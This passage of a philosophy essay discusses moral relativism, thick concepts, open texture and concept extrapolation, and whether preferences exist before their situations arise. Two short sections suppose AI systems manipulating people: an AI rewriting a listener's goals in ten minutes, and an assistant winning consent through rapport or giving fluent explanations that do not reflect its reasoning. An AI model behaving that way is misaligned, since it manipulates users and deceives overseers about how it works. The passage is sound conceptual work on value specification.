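The reader has to withhold only her verdict on the vanished way of life as a whole. She can still say that dead kings don't control the weather, since a belief about causes can be false whoever holds it. She can also call a particular king brave or treacherous, because Williams allows words for virtues and vices even in notional confrontations. He warns, though, that this usually means considering people apart from the practices they lived by, and so not seeing them realistically. Criminals and dissenters are a special case, because even their contemporaries didn't see them as living entirely by local values. And if the reader came across a living society that sacrificed captives, she could condemn it outright, since Williams thinks all confrontations between present-day cultures are real.

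### Thick concepts

Unlike the reader, the king would have described the killing in terms of piety and what a ruler owes his ancestors, perhaps in words that have no English equivalent. Williams calls such concepts thick, because they describe and evaluate at once. His examples from our own society include coward, lie, brutality and gratitude. The facts about an act determine whether it is brutal, and if it is, people have a reason not to do it.

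Prescriptivists split such a concept into a plain description and a recommendation. An outsider could then keep the description and drop the recommendation. Williams doubts that this generally works. To know which new cases a concept covers, one has to understand why people care about those cases, which may otherwise seem to have nothing in common. An outsider can gain this understanding through imagination, without having to share the values.

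Williams imagines a "hypertraditional" society, whose members all use the same thick concepts and never ask whether they should. The headman remarks that a boy is F, where F is one of these concepts. A visitor who understands F can tell that the headman has applied it correctly, but she can't call the boy F herself, because she doesn't live by the concept. Williams uses school slang to show how someone can consistently accept a statement as true but not make it herself. If only pupils may call a certain building "Weeds", an outsider can't properly say that Robertson is at Weeds, but she can agree that a pupil who said so spoke the truth. The cases differ in that the outsider has another name for the building, while the visitor has no other word for F.

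A judgement in one society's terms may therefore have no counterpart in another's, and people can lose the ability to make it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006) explains that people who know when to call something brutal can have knowledge about brutality, which they lose if the concept and its social context disappear. Williams thinks reflection often has this effect. Once people ask whether their concepts are good ones to live by, they may find that they can't go on using them, and they can't choose to go back to a time before they asked. This is one reason nobody can now recreate a contented hierarchy of the past. If such hierarchies ever existed, their charm depended on people not understanding how they worked, and recreating one now would require someone to stop people from asking questions.

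Thick concepts help to explain why we can't adopt distant outlooks, but they don't show that we can't judge them. Although the reader can't use the king's terms as her own, she can still say in her own terms that he killed a helpless prisoner. Williams thinks that is enough to condemn a living society.

### Fricker's objections

Miranda Fricker asks why the words we use to condemn a present act shouldn't be enough to condemn a past one. In *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, she agrees that we must know what an act meant to the people who did it before we judge it. But she takes this as a reason to study history, and sees nothing that makes judgement inappropriate once we have.

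She also argues that Williams's test draws the line between societies in the wrong place, because it puts some living societies, as well as the Victorians, beyond our judgement. A group of Western liberals couldn't authentically take up the moral life of a Yemeni village, so by his test that confrontation should be notional too. But Williams wants us to be able to judge all present-day cultures.

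A defender could put less weight on conversion and more on practical engagement. Williams says it matters most whether people have to settle which life one group or the other will live. Societies that trade, fight and receive each other's migrants have to settle this, even if neither could adopt the other's outlook. Fricker considers a similar reading and replies that it would put the Victorians and the samurai equally beyond judgement, because we have no practical dealings with any of the dead.

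Perhaps engagement with another society comes in degrees. Some people still hold Victorian ideas about class and sex, so an argument about the Victorians is partly an argument with people alive today. Hardly anyone now wants to offer captives to their ancestors, as the Shang did. This is probably the best version of Williams's view, and it fits his remark that other societies lie at varying distances. But it shows only that condemning the Shang has little practical use, and the condemnation could still be correct.

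Williams might resist this last step, since he doesn't think there are objective moral truths for an idle judgement to match. But as Fricker points out, someone can think that values depend on human attitudes and still apply her own values to everyone who ever lived. In *Bernard Williams as a Philosopher of Ethical Freedom*, Fricker (2020) later traced the relativism of distance to his conviction that universal rationality leaves it largely open how one should live. That explains why the view appealed to him, but it gives the rest of us little reason to hold it, because someone who doesn't arrive at her way of life by pure reason can still condemn the alternatives.

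### Keeping the judgement and dropping the blame

Fricker suspects that much of the appeal of the relativism of distance comes from a worry about blame. Williams ridicules the idea of judging the past like "Kant at the court of King Arthur", and thinks it foolish to call everyone who lived before liberalism bad or stupid. Fricker proposes giving up only the blame. Under her relativism of blame, we shouldn't blame people for a wrong if their historical or cultural position prevented them from seeing that it was wrong.

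Fricker gives the example of a schoolmaster who caned boys a few decades ago, without sadism or self-deception, when people generally thought caning was proper discipline. He acted badly, because he assaulted children, but he isn't blameworthy. A colleague who already saw caning as brutal but carried on would be blameworthy, though we might not blame him much if he risked losing his job by stopping. If criticism of caning was spreading and a teacher complacently ignored it, she thinks we can feel "moral-epistemic disappointment" at his lack of imagination, which stops short of blame.

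Fricker's principle doesn't excuse everyone in the distant past. She is willing to blame Henry VIII for the death of Anne Boleyn, because plenty of people in Tudor England could see that it was wrong to kill a wife for disappointing her husband.

Fricker excuses a man whose whole society misled him, but not a present-day teacher who thinks beating children is normal because adults beat him as a child. This is a difficulty for her view because neither man chose what formed him. She accepts that this involves moral luck, and replies that we already treat the two differently when we ordinarily blame people. She also accepts that the line between cultural and personal ignorance is vague, and a boy who grows up among gangs might fall on either side of it. But these problems concern whom to blame, and don't affect her claim that we can judge the act.

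### Ancient slavery

Slavery in Greece and Rome is an obvious test of this view. No group could now live by the outlook of an Athenian slave-owner, yet hardly anyone hesitates to say that Athenian slavery was wrong. Fricker can agree that it was wrong and then ask how far to blame the owners, whereas Williams seems committed to calling the judgement inappropriate.

His best reply comes from his discussion of justice. We can see a whole society realistically and still call it just or unjust, without asking who was to blame. Williams feels some pull towards relativism even here, because modern standards such as equal rights seem irrelevant to a medieval hierarchy. People in the Middle Ages knew that other societies were organised differently, but it is far from clear that they had any alternative themselves. But we can't accept their belief that religion or metaphysics made their social order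 necessary.

Against this, he notes that past societies had their own conceptions of justice, from which ours descend. Critical theorists also urge us to ask whether people accepted a justification of power only because of the power it was supposed to justify. If slaves thought their condition natural because their masters controlled what they heard, their acceptance does little to justify it. So Williams allows that justice may be an exception to the relativism of distance. The older conceptions are in real confrontation with modern ones because we aren't sure what to make of them and they still have some claim on us.

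This works well for slavery. Aristotle reports that some people thought it contrary to nature and therefore unjust, so a modern critic needn't use an idea that nobody at the time could have understood. But Fricker calls the exception ad hoc, since many of our other moral concepts also descend from earlier versions. She seems right, at least about cruelty. If we may call ancient slavery both unjust and cruel, it is hard to see which important criticisms we must still withhold.

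Williams sometimes puts his view more weakly. In a late paper on human rights, which Fricker quotes, he describes the relativism of distance as a view about judgements that people "need not make". On that version, we may condemn Athenian slavery, but we have no duty to go through history judging past societies. Few people would disagree with that or call it relativism.

### Hurd's attack

The legal philosopher Heidi Hurd criticises Williams in *Moral Combat* (1999), a book mainly about perspectivalism, the view that moral obligations vary with a person's role. On this view, a judge could have a duty to punish someone for doing what that person ought to have done. Hurd wants to show that morality doesn't set people against each other in this way. Her argument assumes that the reasons that make an act right hold for everyone, so she must first refute relativism. Porto Macedo sets out her objections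 and defends Williams.

Hurd argues that the idea of a real option makes no sense. If reality is relative to a system of beliefs, anyone who adopts an opposed system loses their hold on reality. If reality is objective, one of two contradictory systems must be false, and Hurd concludes that the false one can't be a real option for anyone. Williams might mean only that people could convert without psychological disruption, but she doubts that an outlook close enough to ours for that could still contradict it.

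Yet people change their minds about abortion and go on with their lives. Their old and new opinions contradict each other, and being able to live by either doesn't make both true. The same point answers Hurd's complaint that two opposed systems couldn't both be options if "right" has the same meaning in each. Porto Macedo's own, more general defence is that Hurd assumes the universal and objective picture of morality that Williams set out to criticise. That is fair as a reading of Williams, but Hurd could reply that she rejects his picture of ethics too.

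Hurd's most serious charge is that Williams lets us appraise only what we already more or less approve of. She argues that we couldn't condemn the most outrageous practices, because our outrage would prevent us from adopting them. But whether an outlook is a real option depends mainly on social conditions, and wicked outlooks can be easy to adopt, as when millions of people took up Nazism. Her charge does hold for practices that are both outrageous and long gone, such as Shang sacrifice, where it amounts to Fricker's question about why we can't judge the past.

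### Societies of the far future

Williams also applies the relativism of distance to the future. People centuries from now may have an outlook that nobody today could live by, which would make our confrontation with them notional. He regards this case as unique because we have some responsibility for their values, at least in that we can choose whether to try to fix those values in advance. He thinks we should refuse to try, because we could only be confident in imposing our values on later generations if we believed those values were objective, and he considers that belief misguided.

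Williams thinks we should leave later generations the resources for an adequate life, along with our knowledge and the practice of free inquiry. We have reason to pass on more than this to our children, but that will do little to determine what more distant generations believe. If new developments gave us greater influence over them, Williams thinks it would be better not to use it. He admits some tension here, since free inquiry itself requires some forms of life rather than others, and a hypertraditional society, for example, couldn't survive it.

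The argument is weaker for the future than for the past. In the paper on human rights, as Fricker quotes it, Williams says that relativism applies to the past because we can't affect it. We can affect the future, so this reason doesn't apply there. Someone choosing between policies that would produce different societies also has to settle what life people will lead, which he said mattered above all. Even if she declines to compare those societies, her choice will help bring one of them about.

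Williams's advice may still be sound. People who suspect that their own values are partly mistaken have good reason to leave their successors free to revise them. But that is a judgement about which futures are better, however distant those futures are from us. This judgement also gives some guidance about the willing slaves, since creating people so that they want to serve clearly fixes their values for them.

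## The view that concepts come apart outside normal cases

Williams thought that a modern reader could understand the Shang way of life well and still have no use for a verdict on it. Someone who meets the house elf, by contrast, may badly need a verdict because she has to decide whether to free him, yet she can't tell whether the word "slave" fits. Knowing more about elves might not help. She formed her concept of slavery in a world where force, suffering and ownership nearly always went together, and it may not yield a single answer about a being for whom they don't.

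Philosophers noticed this feature of ordinary words well before Armstrong applied it to preferences. Most of their examples involve everyday things such as cheese, cats and the rules of a public park.

### Words and unforeseen cases

In section 142 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein observes that we know what to say in normal cases, and that this becomes more doubtful the more abnormal a case is. His example is weighing a lump of cheese to find its price. If lumps of cheese often grew or shrank for no obvious reason, a grocer could still weigh one, but there would be no point. A better definition of weight wouldn't help him, because the practice relies on the unstated fact that cheese doesn't often change size this way.

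Elsewhere in the book, Wittgenstein considers how people tell whether a colour is the same as yesterday's. They can look at a sample, rely on memory, or combine the same two chemicals again and look at the result. Sometimes they trust their memory and conclude that the sample has changed. At other times the mixture looks brighter than they remember, and they conclude that they must be misremembering. No single test always takes priority, and people rarely notice this because the tests usually agree.

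In 1945 Friedrich Waismann named the general point "open texture". Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, define a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the other facts determine whether the word applies. Suppose a man says there is a cat next door, then goes to look, strokes it and makes it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. The man could call it a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and Waismann thought that nothing in the past use of "cat" determines which is correct. He had read drafts of Wittgenstein's book, and Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, traces one of Waismann's key examples to Wittgenstein's work.

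Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people can agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. They can't close the gaps in "cat" this way, because they don't know where the gaps are until a strange case turns up. Margalit's *Open Texture* explains that we cannot envisage every state of affairs in which we might have to apply a word. Waismann used the idea against verificationism, the theory that a statement has meaning only if observation could verify it. If even "there is a cat next door" can never be verified conclusively, conclusive verification is too strict a standard for meaning.

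In later papers, Waismann imagined a world where days and hourglasses kept no constant ratio to each other or to anything else. Its inhabitants would have several ways of timing an event, and the results would disagree. He asked whether time in that world would still be what it is now, and replied that we have no definition of "time", only a large number of interconnected uses of the word.

Some cases that were once strange have since become real. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn on the word "mother". For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child and usually raised it. Reproductive technology can now divide these roles among three women, and Blackburn thinks it is fruitless to ask which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts add that people often use a word on the assumption that certain things go together, and that its open texture becomes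 apparent when they don't. They think speakers can easily remedy this by deciding the new cases one way or the other, letting the word have two meanings, or coining terms like "gestational mother".

New terms for the different kinds of mother let a judge describe the situation accurately, but she still has to decide which woman has the stronger claim to custody. The old rule that a child belongs with its mother doesn't settle this, because it was never used to choose among women who are each the mother in some sense.

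### Hart and Quine

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart saw that the same gap exists in what people want. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he discusses a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly excludes cars, but it is unclear whether it excludes a child's electric toy car. MDWiki's *Friedrich Waismann* notes that Hart's cases are more mundane than Waismann's. Hart thinks lawmakers' aims are unsettled because they can't foresee every combination of facts. When they banned vehicles, they preferred a quiet park to the convenience of drivers, but they hadn't compared quiet with the pleasure children get from toy cars. When a toy car arrives, someone has to make that comparison, which gives the rule a more definite aim.

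Lon Fuller had objected to an earlier version of this example that we apply a rule by asking about its purpose, even where the words seem clear. He imagined patriots who want to mount a wartime truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is obviously a vehicle, but the rule may not be meant to exclude it. Fuller is right that a rule's purpose settles many cases that its wording doesn't, and perhaps the truck is one of them. The toy car is harder, because the lawmakers' purpose doesn't include a view on how much noise a child's enjoyment is worth.

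W. V. Quine made a related point in 1972 about the phrase "the same person". Philosophers ask, for example, whether a traveller survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy on Mars. PhilPapers' *Puzzle cases in personal identity* describes the method as separating features of our identity that typically occur together. The traveller's memories and character continue on Mars, but her body doesn't. Quine thought that looking for what sameness of person logically requires in such cases assumes that words have "some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested them with". Parfit (1984) quotes this remark in *Reasons and Persons* and replies that most of us do have strong beliefs about these cases, which raises the separate question of whether those beliefs are evidence.

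The remark applies to moral words. People have needed the word "slave" to record who owned whom, to pass laws and to campaign for abolition, but never to describe beings whose makers designed them to serve. Past needs can't limit moral words very strictly, though, since reformers managed to extend "cruelty" to the treatment of animals by pointing out that animals suffer as people do. That extension was easy because the feature people objected to was present in the new case. It is much less clear how to extend a word when only some of the features people objected to are present.

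### Webs of connotations

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* (2018), Armstrong explains how this happens by imagining a neural network trained to sort pictures of black cats from pictures of white dogs. The trainer may think she has taught it to recognise cats when she has really taught it to recognise colours. While the network sees only these pictures, there is no fact about which it has learned, because every cat is black and every black animal is a cat. Only a white cat or a black dog could separate the two features, and the training did not settle how the network should label either animal.

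Armstrong therefore defines understanding relative to a range of situations. Something inside a person or machine stands for a feature of the world within a given range if knowing the first lets you predict the second well there. In a laboratory, a thermostat's reading stands for the temperature. If someone leaves its thermometer in the sun, the reading will be too high. If someone replaces the wire leading into the thermostat, the reading may have nothing to do with temperature, and it then makes more sense to say the thermostat measures electric current. A person asked to report the temperature would move the thermometer into the shade, so her understanding covers a wider range, but a clever enough adversary could fool her too.

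A concept's web of connotations also depends on the range. Today, the web for "cat" includes having paws, bearing live young and, slightly less reliably, having fur. Armstrong thinks that within a century or so most cats might come from artificial wombs, and live birth would then drop out of the web. Hardly anyone would doubt that these were still cats, so losing one feature does not always damage a concept.

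The connotations of slavery include force, misery, a wish to escape, legal ownership, and labour for someone else's benefit. Someone who learns about slavery from history could recognise it by nearly any of these, and has never had to ask which of them she objects to. Only the last two apply to the house elf, so her tests give different results, and she can't work out from her past judgements which to follow. In *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, Armstrong adds that a preference usually weakens when its connotations no longer occur together, because some of those that supported it are missing or even reversed.

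He thinks the old connections between ideas about sexuality have already broken down. For instance, sex outside marriage used to carry a serious risk of pregnancy and disgrace, and contraception removed much of that risk. Someone who had disapproved only because of the risk then had much less reason to disapprove, but someone who thought God forbade it had as much reason as before. Before contraception, the two might have agreed about every case they discussed without either knowing which kind of objector she was.

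Some concepts also stay well defined in more situations than others. Armstrong thinks that "good", applied to a human being, stays well defined across a wide range of situations, as long as humans remain much as they are, while "natural" stops being well defined much sooner. We can call a person good if she is kind, considerate and loyal, since these traits tend to go together. For other kinds of agent, we would have to choose between a broad meaning that keeps as many of these connotations as possible and a narrower, more exact one.

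Temperature is a successful example of the narrow approach. It began as a refinement of the feeling of heat, but it matches that feeling rather badly, because fever, chills and even anger affect how hot we feel. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the similar example of "mass" after the discovery of special relativity. "Concept extrapolation" is Armstrong's later name for the problem of extending concepts to new situations. In both examples, physicists could prefer one extension because it produced better laws and predictions. There is no comparable test for a more exact concept of goodness, and anyone who adopted one for its precision might be discarding what she used to care about.

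Goals, like concepts, can stop making sense outside normal cases. In *Go west, young man!*, Armstrong describes "going west" as a clear aim until the traveller reaches the edge of his map. At the North Pole, every direction is south. If the traveller wanted to go west to find cheap land, he can still look for it, but if he simply wanted to go west, he has no way to continue.

### Bleggs, rubes and the leftover question

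Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people often keep asking whether a concept applies after they have answered every real question. In *How An Algorithm Feels From Inside* (2008), he imagines a factory worker who sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, from red cubes, called rubes. The factory separates them because bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. Nearly all bleggs also glow in the dark. But about 2% of the blue eggs contain palladium, and these are just as likely to glow as other blue eggs.

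Suppose the worker picks up a blue egg with palladium in it and asks whether it is a blegg. He should treat it as a rube when choosing which bin to put it in, but as a blegg when predicting whether it will glow when he turns off the light. Even after he has checked its colour, shape, metal and glow, he may still feel that there is a further question about whether it is *really* a blegg. Yudkowsky thinks this feeling comes from how the brain stores categories. A network that links every feature to a central "blegg" unit is fast and takes little computation, but the activity of that unit can still vary after all the features are known, and from the inside that feels like an unanswered question about the egg.

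He explains the old puzzle about a tree that falls in an empty forest the same way. The tree makes the air vibrate, but nobody hears it. Vibrations and hearing usually occur together, and once we know that only the vibrations occurred here, there is nothing more to find out about whether the tree made a sound.

Someone who asks whether the house elf is really a slave may be unsure what she wants, not just which label to use. The factory worker sorting the palladium egg can set the label aside because he already knows that he wants to get the metals into the right bins. If she is only arguing about a label, we can likewise tell her that she already knows everything there is to know. But if her conviction was simply that slavery is wrong, she attached it to the central unit rather than to any one of the features around it. Dropping the word then leaves her with an accurate description of the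 elf but no opinion about his situation.

### The conversation that is also brainwashing

Armstrong's example of a ten-minute conversation that is also brainwashing is a moral equivalent of the palladium egg. People judge whether persuasion is acceptable by its manner, such as whether the speaker makes threats or stops the listener from leaving, and by its results. In this case the two tests give different answers. Armstrong notes that moral intuition, the law and most political ideals since the Enlightenment all permit such a conversation. They could do so regardless of the results because the results of a conversation were usually minor.

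He doesn't know how hard it would be to rewrite someone's goals this quickly, but he thinks an AI may be able to do it, since people have fallen in love in less time. He warns that we couldn't find out what people want in this case by asking them or watching their choices. Both methods would show that people don't object to ten-minute conversations, but it would be hard to tell how much of this tolerance depends on what such conversations normally do.

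Many readers will nevertheless condemn the conversation at once, because they care more about the enslaved listener than about the speaker's good manners. So tests can conflict without leaving people undecided. A harder case is a speaker who uses only sound arguments. The listener examines and accepts each step, and after ten minutes she has abandoned everything she used to believe. This is an ideal discussion if judged by the manner of persuasion, but its results look the same as those of the brainwashing. Someone who had always assumed that good arguments change minds slowly may have no settled view of this case.

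Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, describes a similar split in two concepts that people might train AI systems to respect. "Consent" ordinarily means explicit approval, but an AI assistant could build an emotional rapport with users, who would then approve things they would otherwise have refused, perhaps without choosing freely. A system could also seem transparent by giving clear and convincing explanations that don't reflect how it reached its answer. Spizzirri argues that collecting new preferences from people won't solve the problem, since they will express those preferences in the old vocabulary. But Spizzirri exaggerates in claiming that these distinctions are new. Swindlers have long won consent by befriending people first, and people often give fluent but wrong explanations of their own behaviour. AI could change how often the two meanings separate, which matters a good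 deal in itself.

### An illustration with two tests

A simple model shows how often two tests disagree as the link between them weakens. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a person recognises a certain wrong by how far an act goes against the victim's wishes and how much it harms him. Each of these two tests gives a score, positive if the act counts as wrong by that test and negative if it doesn't. Across situations, both scores follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one. Their correlation is *r*, so they always match at *r* = 1 and are independent at *r* = 0.

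The probability that the two scores have opposite signs is arccos(*r*)/π. If the first score is *X*, the second can be written as *rX* + √(1 − *r*²)*Z*, where *Z* is an independent score with the same distribution as *X*. If *X* and *Z* are the coordinates of a point on a plane, the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The first score changes sign across one line through the centre and the second across another, and the angle between these lines is arccos(*r*). The signs differ when the point falls in either of two opposite wedges with that angle. Together the wedges take up 2 arccos(*r*) of the full circle of 2π, which gives the formula.

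| Correlation between the tests | Opposite signs | Opposite signs, with both scores at least one standard deviation from zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | about 10% | less than one in a billion |
| 0.5 | about 33% | about 0.8% |
| 0 | 50% | about 5% |

The last column probably matters most. At a correlation of 0.95, the tests disagree in one case out of ten, but at least one score is almost always close to zero in those cases, so the person can dismiss them as borderline. She almost never meets an act that is clearly wrong by one test and clearly permissible by the other, so she gets no practice in choosing between them. At a correlation of zero, about one case in twenty is like this. With a third test, equally correlated with the other two, the chance that the tests don't all agree is one and a half times the chance for two, or about 15%, 50% and 75% at the same correlations.

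The model treats distant situations as random draws, which makes them look better than they are. Someone who creates willing slaves does so deliberately and could design them to pass the consent test every time, however badly they do on other tests. The assumption that scores average zero is also unrealistic, because it means that half of all acts fail each test. If most acts comfortably passed both tests, disagreement would be rarer overall.

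More importantly, the model assumes that both tests still give a score. If a master designed his slave's wishes, it may be unclear what would count as going against them, which is closer to Waismann's problem than to a disagreement between two clear results. The model also gives neither test priority. But a person who cares only about harm, and has used people's wishes merely as a sign of it, can ignore the wishes when the two diverge. For her, the concept has a core that decides the difficult cases. The strongest objection to Armstrong's view is that many of our concepts have such a core.

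### Whether an underlying property decides

People recognised gold by its colour, weight and softness long before anyone knew about atoms. In the 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that even then, the word "gold" referred to whatever had the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, which turned out to be the element with atomic number 79. Fool's gold was therefore never gold, even when everyone believed it was. On this theory, when the everyday tests disagree, the underlying nature determines which of them is right, so even a strange case that is very hard to judge has a correct answer.

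In the case of Waismann's cat, this suggests that the man next door doesn't yet know enough biology. Ben-Yami complains that Waismann doesn't properly distinguish points about meaning from points about knowledge. The complaint has some merit here, because not knowing what to say is poor evidence that no answer is correct.

Waismann asked what we would say about a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Shapiro and Roberts, who take no side on whether nature has fixed divisions, point out that words for natural kinds can apply only in worlds with much the same divisions as ours. They also ask what it takes for a word to be meant to pick out a natural kind, and note that classification depends on purpose. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce, while a biologist groups them with oranges. These doubts are stronger for slavery than for gold, because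 slavery has no science whose classifications everyone defers to.

Richard Boyd tried to extend the theory to moral terms in *How to Be a Moral Realist* (1988). He thinks goodness is a cluster of things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life. The cluster also includes the social and psychological mechanisms that make these things support one another. In his view, "good" refers to this cluster because the cluster influences how people use the word, in a way that tends to make their beliefs about goodness more accurate over time. If he is right, someone could be mistaken about the willing slaves much as a prospector can mistake fool's gold for gold.

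But Boyd's cluster looks very much like a web of connotations, with an explanation of why they occur together. The explanation relies on mechanisms that operate among human beings with roughly human needs, and designing a creature to enjoy servitude interferes with those mechanisms. Boyd also accepts that such clusters, like biological species, leave some cases indeterminate. On his theory, many unfamiliar moral questions would have a correct answer, but the question of the willing slaves could easily be an exception.

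The political philosopher Philip Pettit offers a more definite account of slavery in *Republicanism* (1997). He argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere with him at will. By this standard, the house elf is a slave, however he feels about it. That settles how to apply the word, but leaves it less clear why we object. We normally object to such power because people who live under it have to flatter their masters and fear their moods. If a reader learns that the elf does neither, Pettit's definition doesn't determine whether she should conclude that she still objects to the power or that she never objected to the power itself.

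### Moral Twin Earth

Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons argued in the early 1990s that moral words can't get their reference in the way Boyd suggests. They adapted Putnam's story about Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in rivers and taps is some chemical other than H₂O. If a visitor from Earth says the liquid isn't water and a local insists it is, they don't really disagree, because they use the word "water" for different substances.

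On Moral Twin Earth, people use "right" and "wrong" much as we do, to decide how to act and to criticise each other. Suppose our use of these words ultimately depends on the consequences of acts, while theirs depends on duties that hold whatever the consequences, because they are more prone to guilt and less prone to sympathy than we are. A visitor from Earth says it is right to break a promise when this helps more people, and a local says it is wrong. On Boyd's theory, they should be talking past each other, like the two people discussing water. Horgan and Timmons think the two obviously disagree about what is right.

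If so, we can't rely on an underlying property of Boyd's kind to settle the question of the willing slaves. But the story doesn't wholly favour Armstrong's side either, because the two peoples apply "wrong" by quite different tests and yet seem to mean the same thing by it. If the word keeps its meaning despite such a large difference, it presumably keeps it in other strange situations too, so someone who can't decide whether the elf is a slave can still ask whether it was wrong to make him. The view that concepts come apart is most convincing for thick concepts such as slavery, consent and brainwashing, which contain a lot of description. It is less convincing for "wrong" itself. But people normally use thick concepts to work out what is wrong, so they may understand the question and have little idea how to answer it.

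Realists have also challenged the story. Janice Dowell, in *The Metaethical Insignificance of Moral Twin Earth* (2016), argues that speakers' intuitions are good evidence about the words of their own language, but that none of us speaks the language of Moral Twin Earth. Using the story to support Quine or Armstrong is also awkward, because Moral Twin Earth is itself very far from any situation in which we learned to say that two people "disagree". If words no longer clearly apply in such situations, we shouldn't be too confident that "disagree" applies there.

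The answer may also depend on what people do later. In *Semantic Norms and Temporal Externalism*, Henry Jackman argues that future use contributes to what we mean now. He points out that we habitually use later conceptual developments to interpret what our ancestors and our past selves said and thought. On this view, if later generations come to agree that house elves are slaves, perhaps that was part of what "slave" meant all along. This may be a fair account of how we interpret the past, but it is little use to someone who has to decide now, particularly if her decision will affect what later generations agree on.

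Even a complete theory of reference would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a person's preference need not match what her word refers to. Someone may want a gold ring for its colour and be just as happy with brass once she knows the difference. Someone else wants real gold and would be upset to learn that her ring was brass. Both use "gold" to refer to the same metal. Similarly, suppose everyone agreed that the elf is a slave. A person who hates slavery because it makes people miserable would have little reason to object to his condition, while one who hates the idea of anyone belonging to anyone else would have as much reason as ever. Someone who has only met cases where both objections apply may not know which of these people she is, and she may not yet be either.

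## Whether a preference exists before its situation is met

Suppose a woman who has always hated slavery hears about the house elves for the first time. After thinking it over, she concludes that she objects to one being owning another. She could describe this as discovering what she had objected to all along, or as making up her mind. The difference matters to anyone who wants to respect her preferences about situations she hasn't met. If she already has a preference about willing slaves, a careful enough question could bring it out. If she forms it while answering, there is no preference to respect until someone asks, and the question may affect which preference she forms.

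Psychologists and economists have argued for decades about whether people have a preference before they face the situation it concerns, mostly by studying gambles, wine and unpleasant noises. These subjects are very different from slavery, but experimenters can ask about the same gamble or noise in different ways and compare the answers.

### Constructed preferences

The psychologist Paul Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference* (1995), borrows a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says "they ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks people are often like the third umpire, constructing a preference as they answer a question or make a choice. He applies this to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar decisions, such as those about careers or surgery. People presumably don't have to construct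 a familiar preference, such as coffee over tea, each time they choose.

His main evidence is that people's preferences can reverse when experimenters ask for them in a different way. He and Sarah Lichtenstein ran one such experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. In a typical pair of bets, the safe bet had an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24, while the long shot had a 2/12 chance of winning 79 and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average. Gamblers chose the two about equally often. But when they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot.

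These gamblers can lose money without playing either bet. Suppose one of them values the long shot at 16 chips and the safe bet at 10, but would rather have the safe bet. If she acts on both her valuations and her preference, she will pay 16 chips for the long shot, swap it for the safe bet, and sell that for 10. She then holds neither bet, as at the start, and has 6 fewer chips. Lichtenstein and Slovic found that some participants kept to their answers even when this made them lose money repeatedly.

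Slovic thinks people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust too little for the odds, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the odds. In a study he ran with Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, nearly two-thirds of the reversals came from people overpricing the long shot. "Overpricing" here means only that the price is higher than their choices imply, so the result doesn't show that the choice is what they really want and the price is a mistake. One could equally start from the prices and say that they choose the long shot too rarely.

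The same thing happens when lives are at stake. Tversky, Slovic and Shmuel Sattath asked people to choose between two road safety programmes, and 67% chose the one that would save more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programmes with one figure missing and filled in whatever would make the two equally attractive. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. People who have to choose can rely on the thought that lives matter more than money, which is also easy to defend to others, while those who fill in a figure must decide how much money a life is worth. An official who used both methods to find out which programme the public prefers would get opposite answers.

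### Discovered preferences

In 1979 the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit these results as applied to economics. They listed thirteen possible flaws in the experiments, including that participants behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. They offered better incentives, allowed people to say they were indifferent, and had economists run the sessions, but to their surprise the reversals persisted.

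Plott later explained such behaviour differently in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996), where he proposed the discovered preference hypothesis. On this view, people have coherent preferences but don't always act on them. They are prone to biases in an unfamiliar task, and their choices come to reflect their underlying preferences only with enough practice and enough at stake.

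Some preferences clearly exist before a person meets the situation they concern. A man who has never eaten an olive may already be disposed to dislike olives, or to come to like them after the first few. When he finds out which, he learns something about himself that was already true.

Two later teams of economists did eliminate preference reversals, in markets where participants made the same decisions repeatedly, saw the results, and lost a lot of money for being inconsistent. Plott's hypothesis predicts this, but so does Slovic's view. People who lose money whenever two of their answers conflict have good reason to make them consistent, and they can do this by changing either answer. To show that people are discovering a preference they already had, an experimenter would have to start them from different answers and find that practice leads them to the same one.

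### Putting a price on an unpleasant sound

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), ran experiments of this kind. In the first, which used ordinary goods, they asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Then they asked for the most each student would pay. Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, and those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95% valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the worse one. The students seemed to know how the products ranked without knowing what any of them was worth.

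The students may have been unsure how much they would enjoy the wine, or vaguely remembered what wine costs. Ariely and his colleagues therefore turned to a high-pitched scream played through headphones, which had no market price and which people could sample in full beforehand. In the first of these experiments, 132 people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology listened to it for 30 seconds. Some then said whether, hypothetically, they would listen again for an anchor price of 10¢. Others answered the same question with an anchor of 50¢, and a third group got no such question.

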